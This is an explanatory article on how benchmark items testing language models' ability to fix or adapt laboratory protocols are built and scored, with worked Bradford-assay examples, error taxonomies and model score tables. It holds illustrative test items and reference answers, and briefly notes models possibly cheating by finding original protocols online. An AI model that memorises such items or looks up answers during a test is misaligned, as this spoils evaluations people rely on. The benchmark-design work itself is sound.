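# Constructing and scoring open-ended test questions on adapting laboratory protocols

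## Protocols, test items and the two ways of changing a protocol

A laboratory protocol is a set of written instructions for a laboratory procedure. It lists the reagents (the chemicals and biological materials used), the quantities, the equipment, the conditions, such as temperatures and waiting times, and the steps in order. Since 2024, several research groups and AI companies have used protocols to test language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They take a real protocol, put a mistake into it or change the circumstances in which someone has to run it, and ask the model what to do. Often many different answers would work, so the marking is as hard to design as the question.

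### What a protocol contains and why scientists change it

One example of a protocol is the Bradford assay, a routine way to measure how much protein a solution contains. It uses a dye, Coomassie Brilliant Blue G-250. When the dye binds protein, the wavelength it absorbs most strongly shifts from 465 to 595 nanometres (nm), so more protein means more absorbance at 595 nm. In the standard version in the manual from Bio-Rad (1998), a supplier of laboratory kits, the scientist mixes 0.1 ml of sample with 5 ml of diluted dye and waits between five minutes and an hour. The scientist then puts the mixture in a cuvette, a small transparent vessel 1 cm across, and measures its absorbance at 595 nm with a spectrophotometer.

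To convert absorbance to protein concentration, the scientist gives three to five solutions of known protein content exactly the same treatment as the unknown samples and plots their absorbances against their concentrations. The scientist then reads the concentrations of the unknown samples off this standard curve.

Small departures from a protocol can matter a great deal. *BioProBench* (2025), a collection of test questions about biological protocols, lists failed experiments among the consequences of minor misreadings. Scientists still have to depart from published protocols. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe adapting a published protocol to a new experiment as routine work, limited by the laboratory's reagents, available instruments and existing results. They work for Benchling, which runs a software platform for laboratory work, and they compared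 96 published protocols with the versions that scientists had modified on the platform.

Scientists make choices even when they follow a protocol as written. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *LabCompiler* that researchers fill in whatever a protocol leaves implicit and decide how to use the instruments they have, so two people may carry out the same text differently. Changing one part of a protocol also tends to require other changes. For example, someone who swaps the cuvette for a smaller vessel must also change the volumes and, less obviously, the standard curve.

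### The vocabulary of a test question

An *item* is one test question together with its source material and scoring key. A *perturbation* is the deliberate change the item's author makes to a protocol, or to its circumstances, to create the item. The *reference answer* is the answer the author recorded as correct, though other answers may also be valid.

Items come in two formats. In *multiple choice*, the test-taker picks from listed options, and the wrong options are called *distractors*. In *free response*, the test-taker writes the answer, which can range from a single line to a full protocol. The early LAB-Bench questions were all multiple choice. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) explains that, for most question categories, models did not seem reliable enough to grade written answers automatically. It also acknowledges that multiple choice lets a model rule out unlikely distractors and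 guess.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader applies to a free-response answer. Liu, Ho and colleagues defend rubrics in *LifeSciBench*, arguing that comparison with a single reference answer misses too much because a response can reach the right broad conclusion and still leave out a key caveat. The grader is often an *LLM judge*, a large language model that scores answers against a rubric or a reference answer. In BenchBench-Protocol, the judge receives the task, the rubric and the response, and scores one criterion at a time.

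### Error items and constraint items

An *error item* gives the test-taker a protocol with an inserted mistake to find or fix. For *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), experts inserted an error that would cause a clear negative result, described that result, and asked which single error caused it. A question writer could easily do the same with a Bradford protocol by changing 595 nm to 465 nm in the measuring step and telling the test-taker that the readings fall as the protein concentration rises. Someone who knows the dye can work out that the instrument is measuring mostly free dye at 465 nm, that protein uses up free dye, and that the fix is to measure at 595 nm.

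A *constraint item* leaves the protocol correct but changes the circumstances. For example, the laboratory may have only a reader for plastic plates and no spectrophotometer that takes cuvettes. The test-taker doesn't have to diagnose a fault, but has to devise a procedure that works with what the laboratory has, and there may be more than one.

This difference matters most to the person writing the key. For an error item, that person knows which line is wrong and can take the correction from the original protocol. Li and colleagues built their controlled test set this way. A constraint item has no altered line, so the key writer has at best a record of one adaptation that worked, which does not show whether a different adaptation would have failed.

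Some cases don't fit clearly into either category. Suppose a protocol says to spin a tube of cells in a centrifuge at 3,000 revolutions per minute for ten minutes. The force on the cells depends on the rotor's radius as well as its speed. At that speed, a rotor with a radius of 16 cm produces about 1,600 times gravity, and one with a radius of 8 cm produces half as much. The protocol works in the laboratory that wrote it, which has the larger rotor, but may leave some of the cells in suspension in a laboratory with the smaller one.

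Nobody has inserted a mistake into the protocol, and its text is the same in both laboratories, though a strict reader might call it wrong for stating the speed rather than the force. How to treat the item depends on the wording of the question. If the author reports that the cells failed to settle and asks why, there is a hidden cause to find, and a grader can mark the answer much like an answer to an error item. The author must then mention both rotors somewhere in the material, or nobody could find the cause. If the author states the smaller radius and asks how to proceed, it is a constraint item. Acceptable answers would be to raise the speed to about 4,240 revolutions per minute, if the rotor can stand it, or to spin for roughly twice as long.

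### The Bradford assay with only a plate reader

The plate-reader constraint has more than one good answer and one very tempting bad one. A 96-well plate is a plastic tray of small wells, each holding roughly a third of a millilitre. The cuvette recipe makes 5.1 ml of mixture, so the volumes have to shrink.

One valid adaptation is to mix 4 µl of sample with 200 µl of dye (a microlitre, µl, is a thousandth of a millilitre) and run a new standard curve in the same plate. This keeps the original ratio of one part sample to fifty parts dye. Bio-Rad's *Quick Start Bradford Protein Assay* (2003), the manual for a ready-to-use form of the dye, uses the same ratio in its plate version, with 5 µl of sample and 250 µl of dye. The manual gives the same linear range for cuvette and plate, 0.125 to 1 mg/ml of bovine serum albumin, a common standard protein. Within this range, absorbance rises in proportion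 to protein, so the curve is easy to read. The drawback is that the sample is so small that a pipetting error of half a microlitre changes the result by an eighth.

Another valid adaptation mixes 10 µl of sample with 200 µl of dye, the volumes in the 1998 manual's plate procedure, again with a new standard curve in the plate. The larger sample is easier to pipette accurately and gives a stronger signal. But the ratio of sample to dye is now one to twenty, which shifts the linear range. For bovine serum albumin, the manual gives a linear range of 0.2 to 0.9 mg/ml in the cuvette and 0.05 to about 0.5 mg/ml in the plate. A scientist with concentrated samples would have to dilute them first. The larger sample also carries more than twice as much of any detergent into the mixture, and detergents interfere with the dye.

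Working laboratories change protocols in both ways. *Oxidative low-density lipoprotein and shear induced calcification*, a study of heart-valve disease, used 5 µl of sample with 250 µl of dye. *ATP and appetite*, a study of minnows, used 10 µl with 190 µl and diluted one muscle sample to bring it into the linear part of the curve. Both studies ran their standards in the plate. Thermo Fisher, another supplier, allows 7 to 10 µl with 250 µl for users who want higher readings. The wavelength doesn't have to be exactly 595 nm either, since Bio-Rad accepts 580 to 610 nm with the ready-to-use dye. A grader using a key that listed only one pair of volumes would mark down a good deal of sound practice.

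A test-taker may scale the volumes down correctly and measure the plate at 595 nm, but then make the mistake of reading the samples off the laboratory's existing cuvette standard curve. Running the standards again can seem unnecessary because the dye and the wavelength are the same as before, and in the 4 µl version so is the ratio.

The light path is shorter in a plate reader, which sends light vertically through the well. In a typical well, 200 µl of liquid is only about 0.6 cm deep, against 1 cm across the cuvette. Both suppliers caution that plate readings can be lower for this reason. The size of the effect follows from Beer's law, A = εcl, where A is the absorbance, ε is a constant for the coloured substance, c is its concentration in the mixture and l is the length of the light path. With the ratio unchanged, c stays the same, and both l and the absorbance fall to 0.6 of their old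 values. With 10 µl of sample instead of 4 µl, the protein concentration in the mixture is 2.43 times as high (10/210 divided by 4/204), so the absorbance is 0.6 × 2.43, or about 1.46 times the cuvette's.

Here is what happens to a sample that really contains 0.4 mg/ml:

| Set-up | Sample and dye | Light path | Result from the old cuvette curve | Result from a curve run in the same set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
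| Cuvette | 100 µl + 5 ml | 1 cm | 0.40 mg/ml | 0.40 mg/ml |
| Plate, same ratio | 4 µl + 200 µl | about 0.6 cm | 0.24 mg/ml | 0.40 mg/ml |
| Plate, more sample | 10 µl + 200 µl | about 0.6 cm | 0.58 mg/ml | 0.40 mg/ml |

Real curves bend a little, so the sizes of the actual errors would differ somewhat from these, but their directions would be the same. The old curve gives a result that is too low in one version and too high in the other, and neither result looks absurd. A new curve removes the problem because its standards have the same liquid depth and ratio as the samples.

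This is a realistic trap for a model. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, a post that accompanied BenchBench-Protocol, reports that models, among other failures, tended to treat a measurement as a result without thinking about calibration.

### Who builds these items, and why

Most test builders want to know whether a model would make a useful research assistant. FutureHouse, the organisation behind LAB-Bench, aims to automate scientific research, and Rodriques called human-level performance on the benchmark's questions necessary, though not sufficient, for a system to be a valuable collaborator. At Benchling, Sivakumar and colleagues argue that tasks experts invent for a test may be correct and plausible but still differ from the changes scientists make at the bench. Li and colleagues are concerned with laboratory automation. Software that translates a faulty protocol into robot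 instructions can produce working code for an experiment that makes no scientific sense, so the protocol has to be checked first.

AI developers also use such items to assess whether their models could help someone do harm with biology, which depends partly on practical laboratory skill. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) includes LAB-Bench in a battery of evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Based on the whole battery, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give meaningful help, and it released the model under stricter safeguards. According to Laurent and colleagues, OpenAI wrote its own free-response version of ProtocolQA, the protocol portion of LAB-Bench. Skill at fixing a failing harmless procedure might carry over to a dangerous one, so developers can learn something from routine protocols without putting hazardous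 ones in the test.

Such assessments still affect how companies classify their models. R&D World reported in September 2026 that Anthropic places its Fable 5.1 model at a level where it could make it easier for someone with a basic technical background to produce biological or chemical weapons.

The field is young. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) includes one test of written laboratory procedure from 2023, BioPlanner, in its survey of scientific benchmarks. LAB-Bench appeared in July 2024 and BioLP-bench that August. BioProBench came out in May 2025, and OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench in the same year. In 2026, LABBench2 appeared in April, LifeSciBench in June, BenchBench-Protocol in August, and the LabCompiler test set and *BenchBench-Cloning* in October.

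## Inserting an error into a protocol

To make an error item, an author takes a working protocol and introduces one error. The edit is quick, but it is hard to ensure that the altered protocol would fail, that it would fail for only one reason, and that a competent reader could work out the reason.

### Building an item step by step

The question writer starts with a source protocol and good reason to trust it. For the LabCompiler test set, Li and colleagues had experts select protocols from SciRecipe, an existing collection of biological procedures. For ProtocolQA2, the protocol part of LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues drew on protocols.io, a website where scientists post their methods, and on STAR Methods, the format the publisher Cell Press uses for them. They also let the experts they had hired submit their own protocols.

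Next, the question writer changes one thing in the protocol, because if there were two errors, a test-taker could find a real one and still miss the one in the answer key. The change also has to read naturally. For example, "incubate at 4 °C" looks as ordinary as "incubate at 37 °C", so only someone who knows what the incubation is for will notice the error.

The author then checks that the change would ruin the experiment. Laurent and colleagues required an "unambiguous negative result", which excludes changes that only lower the yield a little. The experts work out what would happen and don't have to run the altered protocol, so the check is limited by their knowledge of the procedure.

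After that, the author decides whether to describe the symptom of the failure or withhold it. A test-taker who knows the symptom reasons back from a result to a cause, as a scientist does after a failed experiment. Without the symptom, the task is closer to proofreading. The test-taker has to judge every step and could reasonably object to weaknesses other than the inserted error. Describing the symptom lets the author dismiss most of those objections, because the other weaknesses would not have produced that result, but it can also give the answer away.

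The reference correction is usually the original line. Someone other than the author should then review the whole item, because the author knows where the error is and can't easily judge how the item looks to a newcomer.

### LabCompiler's four kinds of error

Li and colleagues sorted their inserted errors into four kinds and wrote a rule for constructing each, along with a list of what the change must not alter. The last column of this table shows their rules applied to the Bradford assay.

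| Kind of error | What changes | What must stay the same | Bradford example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter or reagent replacement | One stated value or reagent gives way to an incompatible one | The operation, the number and order of steps, and all unrelated values | "Measure at 465 nm" instead of 595 nm |
| Critical-step deletion | One complete step disappears, although a later step depends on it | Every other step, apart from renumbering | No step for diluting the dye concentrate |
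| Cross-step inconsistency | A later step stops agreeing with an earlier one about a sample, quantity or material | All unrelated steps, and the altered line must look plausible by itself | Step 2 makes five standards and step 6 plots seven |
| Ambiguity | An exact instruction becomes too vague to follow | The operation and the step order, with no new concrete value in place of the old one | "Mix some sample with the dye" |

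They generated about 4,000 candidates and used automated checks to test whether each contained the intended kind of error in the intended place, with no second error and no other change to the protocol. They kept 600 of each of the four kinds, or 2,400 in all, and may have dropped some of the rest only to keep the groups equal. They set aside 100 of each kind as practice material for their own system and used the remaining 2,000 for testing. No source protocol appears in both sets.

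Five reviewers then audited 20% of the test items, 100 of each kind. They had doctorates and roughly three to five years of laboratory experience, and they earned $5 per item. They checked the label, the location of the error, whether the reference correction produced a coherent protocol, and whether the rest of the text was intact. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 400 items failed. The other 1,600 had only the automated checks, which can confirm that a step is missing but are much less reliable for judging whether the experiment needed it.

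*BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication of how often such items turn out to be doubtful. The team built a comparable set of altered protocols to train and test an error-detecting model. They removed 147 of 2,796 test records, about 5%, mostly because reviewers' doubts remained unresolved. At a similar rate, about a hundred of Li and colleagues' 2,000 items would have been doubtful, but this is only a rough guess because the two groups used different procedures.

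Li and colleagues also collected 259 naturally occurring errors from protocols written by teams in iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology. Experts looked for mistakes in the protocols and wrote corrections, earning $10 for each item kept. They kept a protocol only if it had one identifiable main defect and a correction they could defend scientifically. They then sorted the defects into the same four kinds.

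### Which errors models can repair

In this test, the model receives the flawed protocol without a list of options, names the kind of error and writes a repaired version. LLM judges compare the repair with the reference correction and give it 0, 1 or 2 points. Li and colleagues rescale these scores to a range of 0 to 100. Here are the results for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

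| Kind of error | Opus 5 names the kind correctly | Opus 5 repair score | GPT-5.6 Sol repair score | DeepSeek-V4-Pro repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 79.4% | 61.2 | 52.6 | 35.0 |
| Inconsistency | 54.4% | 56.2 | 55.3 | 47.7 |
| Deletion | 78.4% | 38.9 | 39.0 | 37.3 |
| Ambiguity | 47.4% | 25.3 | 26.8 | 23.7 |

The deletion row stands out because Opus 5 recognises a missing step about as reliably as a wrong reagent, but its repairs score far lower. A likely reason is that the four kinds of error leave different amounts of the answer in the text. When two steps disagree, one of them usually still contains the right number. When a reagent is wrong, the model can often work out the right one from general knowledge. When a step is deleted, the model has to write a replacement that agrees with a step it has never seen. Changing "add 500 µl" to "add an appropriate amount" may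 also remove the 500 from the text entirely.

Another of Li and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They tested LabCompiler, a system built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that proposes a repair, checks it against the original text and tries again if the check fails. Compared with a single attempt on 400 items, this loop helped most when the text contained something to find, adding 10.4 points for inconsistencies and 9.1 for replacements, but only 3.3 for ambiguities and 1.7 for deletions.

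The low score for ambiguity may partly reflect how the test works rather than how well the models understand laboratory practice. A model can lose points for filling in a sensible volume that differs from the original, because the judge uses the original as its reference. Under Shao and colleagues' labelling rules, an unspecified parameter or an omitted optional detail is not by itself an error. Li and colleagues restrict the category to details that are critical to the procedure, but someone still has to decide which details are critical.

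An overall average therefore depends heavily on the mix of errors. Li and colleagues gave each kind of error a quarter of the items, but nothing suggests that mistakes in real laboratories are evenly split. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's repair score would have been twice as high on a test with only inconsistencies as on a test with only ambiguities.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The iGEM items show how far planted errors resemble the ones people make. These are the averages for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone, for LabCompiler, and for LabCompiler with a "memory" of troubleshooting notes that it had compiled from the 400 planted practice errors:

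| System | Kind named correctly, planted errors | Kind named correctly, natural errors | Repair score, planted errors | Repair score, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.8% | 43.6% | 35.9 | 39.5 |
| LabCompiler | 66.9% | 54.4% | 46.9 | 45.8 |
| LabCompiler with memory | 77.6% | 76.8% | 54.0 | 55.5 |

Natural errors were about as easy to repair as planted ones. With only 259 natural items, gaps of three or four points could be due to chance. Without the memory, however, both systems were clearly worse at classifying natural errors than planted ones. This makes sense if real mistakes fit less neatly into the four categories than errors written to fit them.

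The best evidence in favour of planted errors is that what LabCompiler learned from them helped it repair natural ones. Its memory contained nothing from the iGEM protocols, yet it raised the repair score by 9.7 points on natural errors, compared with 7.1 on planted ones.

Li and colleagues also conclude that their method has a larger advantage on natural errors than on planted ones. This is only partly true when the method is compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model it runs on. From planted to natural errors, the full system's lead in naming the error grows from 26.8 points to 33.2, but its lead in repair shrinks slightly, from 18.1 to 16.0. Without the memory, both leads shrink.

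The comparison also favors planted errors more than a random sample of student mistakes would, because the experts discarded protocols whose defects they could not identify or correct with confidence. Scoring required this, but it removed the cases least like a planted error, such as two small mistakes that do harm only together. The results support using planted errors to measure whether a model can fix a single, well-defined defect, but they provide little evidence about protocols with several vague defects.

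### Five designs compared

Several test sets before LabCompiler's also used inserted errors. Their designs differ enough that "finds errors in protocols" means something different for each.

ProtocolQA has the simplest design. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a free-response version of 108 ProtocolQA questions, which introduce "egregious" errors into common published protocols, describe the laboratory result and ask how to fix the procedure. For the 125 items in ProtocolQA2, Laurent and colleagues kept the described result but used longer and more complex protocols. In some cases the model has to find the error in the protocol as published, for example in a PDF. The prompt asks for only one error because models otherwise tend to suggest several.

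The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes BioLP-bench as a test in which the model has to identify the mistake that would make an experiment fail while ignoring harmless changes. The questions cover 11 techniques, including routine ones such as PCR, which copies DNA, and require written answers. The best of the four open models in the report, gpt-oss-120b, scored 25%.

In *BioProBench*, a language model inserts the error by making a minimal change to a correct passage from a published protocol, such as altering a number. Constraints specify the type of error in advance, and experts check every item in the test set. The test-taker sees no symptom of the error and only has to say whether the passage is correct. Ten models from 2025 or earlier got between 56% and 65% right, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo was usually right when it reported an error, but it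 caught only 16% of the errors.

A yes-or-no answer can also be right for the wrong reason, and scoring only the verdict doesn't reveal this. In a variant of the task where models had to explain their verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 69% of the passages correctly but scored only 39% on whether its stated reason matched the inserted error.

For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down protocols they had personally used. For each protocol, the scientist then wrote three questions that introduced subtle or realistic mistakes in how someone carried it out, such as poor homogenisation technique, and described the failed outcome. After independent expert review, the set had 52 protocols and so 156 questions.

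| Test set | Who writes the error | Symptom given? | Source protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | FutureHouse's question writers | Yes | Published |
| ProtocolQA2 | Hired experts | Yes | Mostly public, some unpublished |
| BioLP-bench | The benchmark's author | No, only that the experiment would fail | Commonly used procedures |
| BioProBench error task | A language model, with expert checks | No | Published |
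| TroubleshootingBench | Scientists who have used the protocol | Yes | Not available online |

Results on one of these sets are a poor guide to results on another. Ivanov, who created BioLP-bench, noted that GPT-4o and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly the same on ProtocolQA (53% and 48%), but 17% and 7.1% on BioLP-bench. He concluded that the tests may not measure what their builders think they do, and that nobody knows what causes the difference. Possible causes are that ProtocolQA gives a symptom and a list of options, while BioLP-bench requires written answers and surrounds the error with harmless changes. Because the tests differ in all these ways at once, the scores can't show which difference made Claude do worse.

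### Published or unpublished sources

Published protocols are plentiful and easy to obtain. *BioProBench* collected almost 27,000 of them. Anyone who doubts an item can look up the original, and many people have had the chance to notice if a widely used protocol doesn't work. But the protocol may be in a model's training data, or the model may find it during the test if it can search the web. When OpenAI gave models a browser for the free-response ProtocolQA, it blocked certain websites and checked the models' browsing for signs of cheating.

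OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench partly to deal with this. In response to outside comments it had requested on its testing methods, OpenAI added a protocol test similar to ProtocolQA but without material that models might have seen. If a scientist had adapted a protocol from a publication, OpenAI required significant changes to at least several steps.

Basing questions on unpublished protocols takes a lot of expert time per question. It also makes the answer key harder to verify, because an outsider can't consult the original protocol and has to trust the scientist who wrote it. A protocol that works in one laboratory may depend on equipment or habits that nobody wrote down. The questions also have to stay unpublished, so other researchers can't check them for mistakes.

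Comparing scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench can't show how much models rely on memory. TroubleshootingBench has unfamiliar protocols, and its errors are also subtler than ProtocolQA's, so either difference could explain a lower score. A better test would put errors of the same kind and difficulty into matched published and unpublished protocols. In the meantime, it makes sense to use both sets, as OpenAI still did when it assessed GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in 2026.

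### Hard cases

An error that is too obvious tests very little. If a Bradford protocol says to wait fifty hours instead of five minutes, a model can spot the mistake without knowing what the dye does. ProtocolQA seems to have had some of this trouble, if its errors were as egregious as OpenAI thought. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on its 108 public multiple-choice questions, 30 points above GPT-4o, though better models and familiarity with the questions could also explain the rise. An author can make an error less conspicuous by choosing a value that is normal elsewhere but wrong in this protocol, such as the 465 nm reading.

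**A change that would not spoil the result.** Suppose a question writer changes the Bradford wavelength from 595 to 600 nm and records this as an error. Bio-Rad accepts 600 nm for its ready-to-use dye, so the altered protocol still works and the answer key is wrong. In a yes-or-no test, a model that correctly passes the protocol then loses the point. The risk is greatest when a language model makes the smallest change it can, so expert checks are especially important for a design like BioProBench's. BioLP-bench uses harmless changes as decoys, so the test-taker has to know which differences matter.

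The source protocol may already contain a mistake besides the one the question's author inserts, and a good scientist who finds it may get no credit. Results on unaltered protocols give some idea of how often models report such mistakes, correctly or not. Claude Sonnet 5 reported an error in 50% of the 1,345 unaltered protocols in the test set of Shao and colleagues, and GPT-6-luna reported one in 43%. Qwen3.8-flash-next reported one in under 10%, but it also missed the error in half of the protocols that had one inserted.

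Most of these reports are probably false alarms, because the protocols are extracts of at most seven steps and a model can easily mistake an omitted detail for a fault. But some could be right. Shao and colleagues accepted the protocols they took from SciRecipe based on that collection's own labels, without further manual review, and they note that a reference does not guarantee experimental success. Before inserting an error, a question writer would do well to show the original protocol to a few experts and investigate their objections. Describing a symptom in the question also helps, because an existing flaw will rarely explain that particular failure.

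A model trained on thousands of Bradford protocols that specify 595 nm can flag 465 nm as an error without understanding why it is wrong. Many scientists would do the same. Remembering standard values is part of competence, and for a well-known procedure it is hard to separate from understanding. But this kind of success may not carry over to a procedure that was not in the model's training data.

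*BioProBench* tested for memorisation, but on a question-answering task. It changed numbers in the passages that models were asked about, and accuracy stayed stable, which the paper interprets as evidence that the models were reading the passage and not reciting the original. This is reassuring for question answering, where reciting the original would produce a wrong answer, but a model could still rely on memory in an error task, where reciting the original produces the right one.

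In another, more worrying experiment, they gave a model a tool for searching the protocols they had built the test from. On the error task, its F1 score, which combines how many errors a model catches with how many of the errors it flags are real, rose from 59% to 82%. With the same tool, accuracy on 108 questions from LAB-Bench rose only from 60% to 64%. The tasks have different formats, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, one would expect such a gap if the tool could often find the original protocol, or a very similar one, and the model only had to compare the two texts.

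Question writers can use an unpublished protocol so that test-takers can't find the error by recalling the original. With a published protocol, they can add harmless decoys by rewording several steps and changing a few values within their safe ranges. The altered protocol then differs from the original in a dozen places, and test-takers can't tell from memory alone which difference ruins the experiment.

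### A Bradford item with detergent in the buffer

Suppose the source protocol measures the protein in egg white. The scientist dilutes egg white two-hundredfold in a salt buffer at pH 7.4, to roughly 0.5 mg/ml, then follows the standard cuvette procedure. The *blank* is the same mixture with plain buffer in place of the sample. It contains no protein, so it should stay brown.

The author inserts one error by adding 1% Triton X-100, a common laboratory detergent, to the buffer recipe. Under Li and colleagues' rules, this is a reagent replacement because an incompatible buffer replaces a plain one. At 1%, the detergent itself turns the dye blue, so the blank appears to contain protein. At 0.01%, the blank would hardly change colour and subtracting its reading would correct for the remaining effect, so the author would have listed a harmless change as an error in the key.

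The symptom is that the blank turns blue. The author should describe the colour and not the instrument's reading, because in many protocols the scientist sets the instrument to zero on the blank, so even a blue blank would read zero.

As it stands, the item isn't finished, because a blue blank has several other possible causes. Each needs a detail in the question to exclude it:

| Rival explanation | Detail that excludes it |
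|---|---|
| Protein got into the blank from a dirty pipette tip or a mislabelled tube | A second blank, from buffer made up afresh with new bottles, also turns blue |
| The dye has gone off, or its maker left out the acid | Plain water mixed with the same dye stays brown |
| Blue dye from an earlier run is stuck to the cuvette | The colour appears in the mixing tube, before anyone pours it |
| The buffer is strongly alkaline, which also turns the dye blue | The recipe gives the pH as 7.4 |

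If the question includes all four details, the detergent is almost the only plausible cause left, and a test-taker who knows nothing about the dye could find it by elimination. If it includes none of them, "someone contaminated the blank with protein" is a good answer that a grader following the key would mark wrong. A reasonable compromise is to state the results for the water and the fresh buffer, mention that the colour appeared in the tube, and leave the pH in the recipe for the test-taker to notice. The question then requires some knowledge of what can turn the dye blue, but the evidence still points to one cause.

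Ending the question with "How would you fix it?" instead of "Which ingredient caused this?" allows several correct answers. The reference correction is to leave out the detergent, but a scientist could also switch to a protein assay that tolerates it. Diluting the finished sample tenfold with water is a worse fix, though it sounds just as good. It would lower the detergent to 0.1%, but it would also lower the protein to about 0.05 mg/ml, well below the 0.2 mg/ml at which the cuvette version's linear range begins.

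Egg white suits this item because its protein is already dissolved, so the scientist loses nothing by leaving out the detergent. In a preparation of cell membranes, the detergent might be the only thing keeping the protein in solution. The scientist would then have to keep the detergent and measure the protein another way, which would turn the error item into a constraint item.

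## Imposing a constraint on a protocol

A *constraint* is a fact about someone's circumstances that makes at least one step of a correct protocol impossible or unsuitable as written. If the fact stopped being true, the original protocol would be a good answer again.

The common kinds are a substituted reagent, missing equipment, a changed scale, a new type of sample and limited time. Benchling describes scientists getting published protocols to work in much these ways, by adjusting them for different instruments, swapping in reagents they already have, and tuning times and concentrations. Each kind tends to require an obvious change and then a less obvious one, as these Bradford examples show:

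| Constraint | Obvious change | Less obvious change |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted reagent: the only protein left for standards is gamma globulin, not albumin | Make the standards from globulin | Globulin gives only about half as much colour, so results look nearly twice as high as earlier ones and need converting before anyone compares them |
| Missing equipment: a plate reader but no cuvette spectrophotometer | Shrink the volumes | Run a new standard curve in the plate |
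| Changed scale: 90 samples instead of nine | Prepare 480 ml of diluted dye for 96 tubes, including five standards and a blank | Work in batches, because reading 96 tubes at one a minute takes longer than the hour for which the colour is reliable |
| New sample type: cell membranes in detergent instead of egg white | Switch to an assay that tolerates detergent | Use that assay's own wavelength, waiting time and standard curve |
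| Limited time: results due in 20 minutes | Wait only five minutes and run three standards instead of five | Measure each standard twice, because one bad standard now distorts the curve more |

### How one change leads to others

The plate-reader constraint can affect more than the standard curve. Suppose the laboratory also has no pipette that is accurate below 10 µl, and its samples contain about 0.8 mg/ml of protein. The scientist then can't use the plate version that takes 4 µl of sample, so they use the one that takes 10 µl. That version is linear only up to about 0.5 mg/ml, so the samples are too concentrated for it.

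The scientist therefore dilutes the samples fourfold, to 0.2 mg/ml. The standards of 0.6 and 0.8 mg/ml, which suited the cuvette, are also out of range, so the scientist makes weaker ones. The scientist must then multiply the results by four. Someone who forgets this will report 0.2 mg/ml instead of 0.8, and anyone who uses that figure to measure out protein for the next experiment will take four times the intended amount.

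A laboratory whose instrument has a 590 nm filter but no 595 nm one also faces a constraint. However, 590 nm is within the range Bio-Rad accepts for its ready-to-use dye, so the scientist can use that filter. An item about this constraint would test a single fact, which a web search could supply.

Items are worth writing when the constraint affects later steps of the protocol. A model may have seen many plate versions of the Bradford assay and be able to reproduce one, but it still has to work out how this pipette and these samples change the later steps. These items are also easier to grade. Test-takers can reasonably choose different volumes, but they all need a new standard curve, and anyone who dilutes the samples has to correct for the dilution. Sivakumar and colleagues designed the BenchBench-Protocol rubrics this way, giving credit for the specific downstream steps a correct answer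 must address rather than for general plausibility.

### Constraints that experts invent

A test builder can ask experts to invent constraints. Liu and colleagues did this for LifeSciBench, a set of 750 tasks from OpenAI. They first surveyed practising scientists about their work and sorted the answers into seven categories of work. One category, design and optimization, covers protocols as well as molecules, assays, DNA constructs and screening strategies. Liu and colleagues don't report how many tasks in this category concern protocols. The 173 task writers had doctorates and at least two years' experience as scientists in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry.

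One design task is to plan how to join three pieces of DNA using Golden Gate assembly, a routine cloning method. The writer fixed the order of the pieces, the length of the overhanging ends, and the length of the stretch where each primer (a short piece of DNA that starts the copying) attaches. The writer also allowed no extra amino acids in the resulting protein. These constraints leave so little freedom that the key can list exact sequences for most of the answer.

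In another task, which Liu and colleagues classify as reasoning, a scientist can record only four colours in an image of brain tissue. The scientist plans to use one for a stain that shows cell nuclei and three for markers that distinguish types of nerve cell, but none of the four shows the body of the cell. Because all four colours are taken, adding a marker that does means giving up one of the planned markers, and the test-taker must decide which. Answers earn credit under the key for noticing that using two of the planned markers together wastes a colour.

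Every accepted task went through at least two rounds of expert review. Among other things, reviewers checked that the key didn't require anything the question hadn't asked for. Each task needed either a verifiable answer or agreement among at least 90% of the experts. A separate group of 453 reviewers later judged the finished tasks, and 98% agreed that they reflected realistic work.

The main advantage of inventing constraints is that the writer knows why each one is there, can state everything relevant about it, and can cover whichever kinds the test needs. The risk is that the writer may choose a constraint because it makes a good question, even if few laboratories ever face it.

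### Changes recovered from practice

Sivakumar and colleagues instead drafted a question and a rubric from each difference between a published protocol and a version that scientists had already modified. A quality check removed questions that were ambiguous, malformed or impossible to answer, and reviewers confirmed that the differences were scientifically meaningful.

At least two independent reviewers then assessed each task. All had a PhD in a relevant field and at least three years' experience as working scientists. They rated the question's relevance and scientific soundness, the rubric's accuracy and reasoning depth, and the task's overall quality. A task stayed in the set only if they rated it "Very Strong" or "Excellent" on everything except reasoning depth, which had no minimum. This left 149 tasks from 96 published protocols in nine areas of laboratory biology. Sivakumar and colleagues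 don't say how many tasks they started with, so readers can't tell how selective the review was.

A single difference between two protocols can lead to very different questions. Suppose the published Bradford protocol uses cuvettes, and the scientist's version uses a plate, smaller samples and new standards. The last column of this table shows a question of each type that someone could write from that change. The numbers are those of BenchBench-Protocol's tasks, sorted by the main thing each task demands:

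| Main demand | Tasks | Share | Bradford illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan audit | 38 | 25.5% | "Here is my plan for moving this assay to a plate. What have I missed?" |
| Interpreting a measurement or result | 35 | 23.5% | "The plate gives 0.24 mg/ml and the cuvette gave 0.40. Which is right?" |
| Troubleshooting | 29 | 19.5% | "Since we moved to plates, repeat measurements disagree. Why?" |
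| Recordkeeping | 23 | 15.4% | "What should I note down so that others can compare these results with last month's?" |
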